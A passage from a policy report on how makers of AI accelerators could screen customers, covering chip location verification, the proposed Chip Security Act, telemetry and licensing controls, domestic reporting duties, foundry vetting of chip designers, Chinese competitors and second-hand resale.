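|---|---|---|---|---|
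| Visit | Exact, on the day | Partly, from records and questions | Very little | Works |
| Location verification | Approximate | No | No | Needs a small outside link or a local visit |
| Telemetry | Approximate, from the network address | Only if it includes account names | Load and hours, perhaps the type of job | Does not work unless the customer sends files |
| Software updates | Approximate, if the machine downloads them | The name on the license | Features the customer asks for | Works, if the maker delivers them by hand |
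| Repairs and parts | Exact, if an engineer goes | Staff the engineer meets | Very little | Works |

An isolated site is one that the customer has cut off from the internet for security.

### Location verification

One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can't be farther away than:

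maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip maker can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a computer at a known location. If the computer is in Singapore and the reply arrives in six milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes Shenzhen. But a slow network in Malaysia could cause the same delay, so a late reply alone doesn't show where the chip is. The maker would need computers reasonably close to its customers, and would have to trust that nobody had copied the chip's identifying key.

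The check therefore works best for confirming that a machine is where it should be. It does not distinguish between two buildings in the same city, or between two tenants of the same machine. If a Chinese company rents a system in Malaysia, for example, the check does not detect the rental because the chip has not moved.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, days after the Super Micro indictment, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). House and Senate leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the last senator whose approval was needed agreed in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had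 not become law at that point, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would allow measures other than location tracking, though it is often described as a tracking law. The committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count. The Commerce Department would choose which measures to require and have a year from enactment to impose them. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not compel makers to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and that the department could accept existing business practices or waive some of the rules.

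This flexibility suits makers of large systems. Cerebras could perhaps meet the requirement by having its engineers record serial numbers when they service a cluster. A visit would cost more than the product for a maker like Tenstorrent, which has sold cards for around $1,000, so an automatic check would make more sense.

Rehman objects that buyers could prepare for periodic inspections, since these may be predictable, and recommends random visits or very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This is a good point for portable hardware. It matters less for a wafer-scale system, which needs special cooling and takes a trained crew to move. But short notice would still help when inspecting records of remote users, which are easier to alter than a machine room.

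The act would also require companies to report diversion. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chipmakers would have to pass on credible information that a product may have gone to a restricted party. ZDNet Korea describes rules on reporting both unapproved movements and changes of end user. The rule on changes of end user could be more valuable than the tracking, because it would require a maker to report a new owner if its engineers found one when visiting a site.

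Two gaps would remain. The text that Rehman quotes applies to products exported or transferred after the rules begin, so it appears to leave out machines already in place. It also concerns chips that end up in the wrong country, so checks on remote use would still depend on the November 2026 rule and the operator's records.

Chipmakers disagree, at least in public, about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, wrote in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to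 requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's memory of the conversation. Even if Foster is right, a start-up may not be able to do the same, because its chip may lack a protected key.

### Telemetry

Many makers of large computers already collect technical data to predict faults. This telemetry might include temperatures, power use, errors, software versions and how busy each processor is. The network address it comes from shows roughly where the machine is, and if the data stops arriving, the maker has a reason to call the customer.

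Data on how heavily the systems run is weak evidence of who is using them. Suppose a buyer says it wants ten inference systems for its own office staff, and they then run at full load through the night and on holidays. The maker could reasonably ask why. The buyer might answer that it processes documents overnight, and the data would look the same if that were true.

Telemetry would be more useful for counting. In the example of the Japanese operator with 30 CS-4 systems, the management software could report how many systems the operator had assigned to each tenant. Cerebras could then see the Chinese subsidiary's share rise from eight systems to 12, which is over the limit in section 744.24. But the operator enters the tenants' names, so it could list the extra four systems under another name. The report would then look normal, so someone would still have to compare it with contracts and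 payments.

A maker may also prefer not to have usage data. Under the EAR, it can't ignore signs of a violation, and usage reports from every customer would contain many ambiguous signs. If BIS later found a diversion, investigators could search years of telemetry for a warning the maker should have noticed. BIS could reduce this worry by stating which signals a maker must follow up, such as a change of country or a month without reports, and which it may disregard.

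### Updates, repairs and parts

A maker has some control over a system for as long as the customer needs support. It can ask who is using the system before sending new software, and it can require the customer to return a broken part or let an engineer fit the replacement. The EAR already support this by forbidding a company to service an item it knows was exported or transferred in violation of the rules.

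The owner of a specialized accelerator probably depends more on the maker than a GPU owner does. Thousands of outside engineers can repair a GPU server or write software for it. For a wafer-scale system, the maker may be the only source of spare parts and of the compiler, the program that translates an AI model into instructions for the chip. Customers may need an updated compiler to run newer models.

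Withholding repairs and updates is a slow form of control. A system that works on delivery can go on running the same model without updates. If, for illustration, one machine in 20 needed a part from the maker each year, a single machine would have an 86% chance of lasting three years without one (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). For a cluster of 20, the chance that no machine needed a part in that time would be only about 5%. Refusing repairs would therefore gradually reduce a large cluster's capacity over a few years but might never affect a single machine. A maker could calculate the real failure rates from its warranty records.

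A software license that expires would act faster. The machine would stop, or lose some functions, unless the maker renewed the license every few months. Of the three tools, only this one comes close to a host's ability to suspend an account. It also works at an isolated site, where an engineer or the customer can bring in the renewal on a storage device. Before each renewal, the maker can require the customer to answer questions about ownership and tenants. The license does not verify those answers, so it works best alongside a visit or an audit of the operator's records.

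### Buyers' objections

Buyers who want control of their own data have reason to dislike these checks. A bank may worry that telemetry would reveal when it trades, and a defense laboratory may not want anyone to know how busy it is. A connection to the maker could also give hackers a way into the system.

The maker can avoid much of the confidentiality problem by collecting less. Location verification needs only the chip's identity, a random number and a time, not the customer's models, prompts or files. An isolated site could send that short message through a device that blocks everything else, or let an inspector run the test inside the building. For usage records, the buyer could hire an auditor who tells the maker only whether the site complies. Telemetry is harder to defend because the details most useful for screening are the ones the customer most wants to keep private.

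The objection about reliability is stronger. If a maker checked 300 machines once a day and 0.1% of the checks failed because of ordinary network faults, it would get about 110 false alarms a year. If each one shut down a machine, few hospitals or banks would buy the product. The maker can avoid most false alarms by acting only after a machine has missed every check for, say, two weeks. It could then telephone the customer, and might next send an engineer and suspend the software only if the customer refused the visit. This would give a dishonest buyer a few weeks of extra use, but that seems acceptable if it keeps honest customers' machines running.

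Customers of small makers also have to consider that the maker might go bankrupt or sell its technology. A machine whose license expires every six months would then stop working through no fault of the customer. To prevent this, the maker could deposit the means of renewal with an independent company, which would take over if the maker closed. But the customer would have to trust this arrangement before signing, and a GPU supplier that didn't use expiring licenses would have an obvious selling point. A small maker is therefore unlikely to adopt them unless its larger competitors have to do the same.

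## Sales that export rules do not reach

Makers check their customers mainly because export law requires it. If a US maker sells to a US developer that installs the machines in its own building, nothing leaves the country, so most of those requirements do not apply.

### A sale inside the United States

BIS has long defined an export as sending hardware or software out of the United States, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The EAR also cover transfers within a foreign country, but not within the United States. BIS can therefore require a license when one Japanese company sells a Cerebras system to another, but not when a company in California sells the same system to one in Texas.

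A few federal rules still apply to the Texas sale. The Treasury's sanctions forbid Americans to deal with blocked people and companies anywhere, so the maker has to check the buyer's name. The EAR forbid selling a controlled item knowing that someone intends to export it illegally. A seller that takes more than $10,000 in cash must report who paid, though few customers pay cash for a computer of this size.

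No federal or state law appears to require a system's maker to find out who owns a US buyer or what the buyer plans to compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't require their hardware suppliers to check them.

Export rules do not cover domestic sales, even to buyers that would concern BIS if they were abroad. If a Chinese company's US subsidiary buys a machine for a building in California, the maker apparently needs no license, because it exports nothing. The maker would need one to ship the same machine to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Japan.

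Congress has shown some interest in domestic buyers, mainly in making sure they get enough chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would stop sellers from prioritizing buyers in countries of concern over US customers.

### Why export checks would miss a domestic developer

Suppose a start-up in Texas orders 100 CS-4 systems. Its founders and investors are American, it isn't on any blacklist, and its data center has enough power and cooling. If the maker chose to run every ordinary export check, the start-up would pass them all.

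The order comes to 120,000,000 TPP, ten times the threshold in BIS's data-center rule. At 16 bits, the systems could perform 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second:

10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 13,300,000 seconds, or about 154 days

The start-up could therefore cross California's threshold in about five months at peak speed, or 13 months at a more realistic 40% of peak. If it trained a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks and released it carelessly, the maker would have found no warning in its export file. Export screening is meant to find foreign adversaries, and BIS's red flags mostly concern where a buyer is, who controls it and whether it might send the goods elsewhere.

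A better questionnaire would help only a little. A developer may not know what its model will be able to do until after training, so an honest answer at the time of sale could still turn out wrong. The maker does know how much computing power it has delivered, and to whom. A domestic duty would therefore be most useful for telling the government who has enough hardware to train a large model. Other laws would have to determine what those developers may do with that hardware.

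### What a domestic duty could contain

The closest published proposal came from four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, in April 2024. Under their framework for extreme AI risks, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers and report large purchases to a federal body. A bill that followed in December, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

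The **size threshold** would determine how many sales the duty covers. Under the executive order of October 2023, anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would have had to report its location and capacity. In September 2024, BIS proposed detailed rules that would have counted only dense speeds, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster would need 1,334 CS-4 systems or about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed. Cerebras probably shipped about 295 systems in 2025, and at that rate it would need more than four years to deliver enough systems for one reportable cluster.

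A lower threshold could start from what a developer can train in a year. The following is an illustration and comes from no published proposal:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 3.17 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
3,170,000 trillion × 16 ≈ 51,000,000 TPP

At this level, a buyer would cross the threshold with 43 CS-4 systems or about 3,200 H100s. The count would have to include machines the buyer already owns, from any maker. Otherwise, a buyer could stay under the limit by ordering 30 systems from each of two suppliers. Neither supplier can see the other's order, so each would have to ask the buyer for the total. The threshold would also miss large clusters used only for inference, unless lawmakers set a lower one for them.

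To check a buyer's identity and ownership, the maker could collect the details that Egan and Heim propose for cloud customers, including the identity of anyone who holds at least 25% of the company. Al Ramiah and colleagues already extend such checks to people who buy compute. Ownership would be difficult to verify because the Treasury stopped requiring US companies to report their beneficial owners in March 2025, and many state registries don't list shareholders. The maker would often have to rely on the buyer's own statement.

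The 2023 order required owners to report large installations, while the senators' framework put that duty on sellers. If both had to report, officials could compare the two reports and ask questions when one was missing. BIS already has a suitable form, the monthly report that makers file when they ship without a license to a US-headquartered company in Malaysia. BIS therefore learns of even one system that an American company installs in Kuala Lumpur, but may not learn of 100 that the same company installs in Texas.

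A **notice of resale** would keep the record current. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners that authorities would update as chips change hands. Its purpose is to stop anyone from secretly collecting enough chips for a large training run. Under a domestic duty, the buyer could send a short notice to the maker and the government before selling or moving a reportable cluster.

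Treating sales and leases equally would stop a maker from avoiding the screening duty by leasing its machines instead of selling them. The senators covered both selling and renting, though they did not discuss leases that put the machine in the customer's building. The same rules would also need to cover hosted access for US customers. The cloud proposal of January 2024 largely exempted those customers, so even if BIS had adopted it, a domestic developer could have avoided a new check on purchases by renting access instead of buying machines.

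| Element | Closest published proposal | Addition needed for on-premises sales |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Executive order of October 2023 | A lower limit that counts all the buyer's machines |
| Identity and ownership | Egan and Heim; Al Ramiah and colleagues | A test for control where no one holds 25% |
| Report of large installations | Senators' framework; executive order of October 2023 | Matching reports from seller and owner |
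| Notice of resale | Shavit's directory of chip owners | A notice before the machines move |
| Sales and leases alike | Senators' framework | Explicit cover for leased machines on the customer's site |

### Objections to a domestic duty

A small maker has fewer people to run checks, and the rules would cost it more per sale than they would cost Nvidia. The threshold removes most of this burden. Tenstorrent could keep selling single cards online without asking buyers anything. A maker that sells 43 wafer-scale systems to one customer is negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and its lawyers will look into the buyer's ownership and finances anyway. Keeping the ongoing record would be a greater burden, because a maker that closes or is sold may have nobody left to do it.

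Buyers may object that a report would reveal their plans to competitors, since an order of this size shows roughly when a developer intends to train its next model. Regulators could keep the reports confidential to limit this risk, as BIS does with license applications. The largest deals are also less secret than the objection implies. Cerebras, for example, had to publish the outline of its OpenAI contract to sell shares. Disclosure would harm a smaller private developer more, and a leak would also give thieves or saboteurs a list of valuable buildings.

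The privacy objection is strongest for the personal details of owners and staff. A birth date and home address help a bank catch someone who opens accounts under false names, but they add little when the customer has leased a data center and hired electricians. A duty to screen domestic customers could require sellers to collect the names of controlling owners, and other personal details only when an investigator needs them.

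Buyers could also turn to suppliers that the screening duty doesn't cover. This would be a serious problem if lawmakers regulated only specialized accelerators, because a developer could buy GPUs instead. To prevent this, the duty would have to apply to any maker or reseller whose hardware passed the total processing performance (TPP) threshold. Few buyers in the United States could then escape it by buying abroad, because they would have to import thousands of chips, and customs officials would see them.

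The government mostly knows who the large developers are today, and some critics would object to a domestic duty on those grounds. OpenAI announces its data centers, and a cluster that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide from the local electricity company. A domestic duty would be useful for finding the exceptions, such as a trading firm that quietly buys enough machines for a frontier model or a front company that collects them for somebody else. Because there may be very few of these, the duty should be small, with most of the effort going into the report.

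### The comparison with DNA synthesizers

The US government has faced a similar problem with synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check each requested sequence against those of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance for them in 2010. These checks don't cover DNA that a laboratory makes itself on a benchtop synthesizer, because the laboratory doesn't have to place an order.

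The department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) therefore extended the guidance to makers of these machines. It recommended that they verify that a buyer is legitimate before the sale. It also recommended that they design the machine to screen sequences at every use, restrict access to legitimate users and log what it makes.

In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy added some pressure with a separate framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA and synthesizers from companies that stated they followed it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The framework's status has been unsettled since, so a manufacturer would need to confirm whether a replacement is in force before relying on either version.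 The 2023 guidance was never legally binding, so it shows what officials thought a seller could reasonably do but gives little evidence of how well sellers do it voluntarily.

The government could use the same method for accelerators. Universities and national laboratories buy specialized machines with federal money, and their funders could tell them to buy only from sellers that meet a screening standard. This would not affect private developers spending their own money, who are the buyers of most concern.

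The comparison between AI accelerators and DNA synthesizers is weakest after delivery. A synthesizer can check a sequence against a list of known dangerous ones before making it. No such list exists for training runs, and a developer can use nearly the same arithmetic to train a harmless model as a harmful one. A synthesizer also needs a steady supply of chemicals, so its manufacturer can notice unusual orders or refuse to fill them, while an accelerator needs little besides electricity and occasional repairs.

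A seller of accelerators has a lighter duty than a synthesizer maker in one respect, because it can skip checks on small customers. A developer needs dozens or hundreds of wafer-scale systems to train a leading model. It makes sense for a synthesizer maker to check every buyer, since one machine in the wrong laboratory might be enough to cause harm.

### Makers outside the United States

A domestic law would bind sellers in the United States, but some makers of specialized accelerators are in other countries. BIS can reach many of them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made chips that meet the thresholds in 3A090 if their production depends on controlled US technology or software, or on a factory whose important equipment depends on such technology or software. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American equipment, and most designers use American software.

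A British or Japanese maker whose chips come from such a foundry must therefore follow the EAR when it sells a machine to Malaysia. BIS kept the product rule's worldwide scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. According to National Law Review, a covered chip stays under US control even after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

The product rule extends export law but still leaves some domestic sales uncovered. BIS could require a license if the Japanese maker supplied an Osaka data center that rents to Chinese companies. It would have no comparable reason to review a sale to a Japanese developer that planned to train a risky model for itself. The Japanese government would have to make its own rule for that sale.

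### How foundries screen chip designers

BIS also uses foundries to check the companies that design chips. Only a few foundries can produce advanced chips, so it is easier for BIS to regulate them than to find every designer.

A designer that wants to evade the controls can lie about its chip. It might order one with a transistor count just under the level that raises suspicion, then pay a different company to package it into a more powerful product. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that the foundry may not be able to tell, because its contract can bar it from examining the design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

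This kind of deception appears to have happened. In 2024 investigators found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

How a foundry can overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a depends on the designer's status:

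| Designer's status | Who qualifies | What the foundry does |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Companies that BIS and other agencies have vetted and listed | Relies on the designer's statement about the chip |
| Authorized | Companies based in Taiwan or listed partner countries, with no parent in an arms-embargoed country | Vets the designer and reports to BIS every quarter |
| Neither | Everyone else | Keeps the presumption unless another route is open |

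The first approved list had 33 companies, including Cerebras, Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent, Alphabet. Groq and Tenstorrent were not on it, so the foundries making their chips needed another way to clear them.

For an authorized designer, the foundry fills in a vetting form on whether the company is genuine, whether anyone in the deal is on a blacklist, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or someone paying too much. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. The quarterly report includes the form and the number of chips sold. BIS allows a month after the quarter ends to file it, so the agency may first learn of a sale four months after it happened.

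From these checks, BIS can learn whether a chip designer is honest about its product and its owners, but almost nothing about the people who will use the finished machines. When BIS considers an application for approved status, it already looks at whether the designer can guard against the "misuse and diversion of computing resources". It could also ask a specialized maker for its customer-screening procedures then, and review them again later. That would influence how the maker screens customers everywhere it sells, although BIS's legal power would remain tied to exports and would be weak for chips made in the United States for US buyers.

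### The November 2026 changes and Israeli designers

In the data-center rule, BIS also narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption. Previously, some foundries and packaging firms could clear a chip by attesting to its transistor count and other features, even if BIS had not vetted the designer. They can no longer do this if the designer or its parent is based in certain countries, including China, much of the Middle East, and the five for which BIS added a license requirement. Foundries now have to check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately.

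BIS also added a license requirement for any advanced 3A090.a chip that a foundry makes for a designer with neither status, whatever the destination.

Israel is a close US ally with many chip designers, but it is outside the groups of countries whose companies can be authorized. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. None of the 33 companies on the first approved list has its headquarters in Israel. An Israeli applicant does not get the 180 days of authorized status that a Taiwanese applicant gets, so it may have to stop production or obtain licenses while it waits.

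The presumption may affect chips unrelated to data centers, since it can apply to chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology, which has been in use for about ten years. An Israeli company makes the Hailo-8, a camera chip far below the TPP limits. If a foundry can't rely on a transistor count to clear a chip like that, it has to treat the chip as a possible data-center processor until BIS approves the designer.

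Foundries appear to be cautious. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC is halting some orders at 16 nanometers and below from Chinese customers without US licenses. Designers must now prove that their chips comply, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that some designers outside China also had shipments held. An unnamed source expected delays for start-ups in many Asian countries. TSMC said it would follow the rules that apply to it but has not confirmed the reported pause.

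Start-ups will probably suffer most. Nvidia has approved status and can wait a few weeks for one batch, but a new accelerator company may have a single chip design and enough money for one production run. BIS learns more about who makes advanced chips, but it risks reducing the number of small makers that offer an alternative to GPUs. BIS could reduce the harm by giving applicants in Israel the same 180 days as those in Taiwan.

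### Chinese suppliers

Huawei, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2019, sells AI systems that compete with American ones and has no reason to help BIS screen customers. BIS has instead tried to restrict the use of Huawei's products. In May 2025 it warned that companies using certain Ascend processors, Huawei's AI chips, risked breaking US export rules because Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of them. A European bank may take that warning seriously, but a company that already avoids American suppliers has much less to lose by ignoring it.

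Chinese makers therefore limit what any US seller can achieve by refusing a foreign customer. If Cerebras turned down an order because it couldn't identify the remote users, the buyer could ask Huawei for a quote. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, combines 384 Ascend chips and delivers about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, equal to four CS-4s on the dense count.

For now, Huawei may not be able to fill many such orders. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. TSMC's restrictions should also hold back other Chinese chip designers. The Straits Times reports that these designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer technology, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

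Huawei's chips are in short supply, and a buyer that switched to them would have to adapt its software and accept lower efficiency. The risk of losing customers to Huawei is therefore a weak argument against screening for now, though it will become stronger if Chinese production grows. It has little force at any time against a US duty to screen domestic customers, because an American developer that installed Huawei's processors would take on serious legal risk.

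### Second-hand machines

A machine will often have more than one owner. Cerebras's CS-4 has about six times the dense computing power of the CS-3, so some owners of older systems will want to replace them. If a start-up fails, its lenders may end up with its accelerators. Neither a lender nor a dealer needs a license to resell these machines to a buyer in the United States.

Export rules apply again when a dealer ships the machine abroad. As the exporter, the dealer must classify the machine, check the new owner and apply for any required license, often with less technical knowledge than the maker. It may not know an unusual chip's speed on dense calculations or have anyone who can inspect a data center. A smuggler can also arrange several domestic sales before the machine is exported, each lawful if the seller doesn't know about the plan.

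The maker can require its first customer to give notice before reselling the machine, or to offer it back first. This promise generally binds only the customer that made it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company that sells a product gives up its patent rights in that product, even if the contract restricts resale. The maker could sue the first customer for breaking its promise, but it couldn't use its patents to stop the second owner from running the machine.

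Software gives the maker more control over resale. The maker normally licenses its compiler and management software instead of selling them, and it can make the license non-transferable. A new owner that wanted support would then have to contact the maker, which could run the same checks as for a new sale. This works well for wafer-scale systems, since few other companies can move and reinstall them, but poorly for accelerator cards that run on open software, which a dealer can sell one at a time to buyers the maker will never hear of.

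A resale rule also has to cover bankruptcy. A court-appointed trustee must try to raise as much money as possible for creditors, and may split a cluster of 60 systems into six lots of ten, each too small to require a report. If the original report stayed attached to the machines' serial numbers, the trustee would have to record all six buyers, and officials could see if one company was behind several of them. A maker could also bid for its old systems, though Cerebras is short of data-center capacity and might have nowhere to put them.
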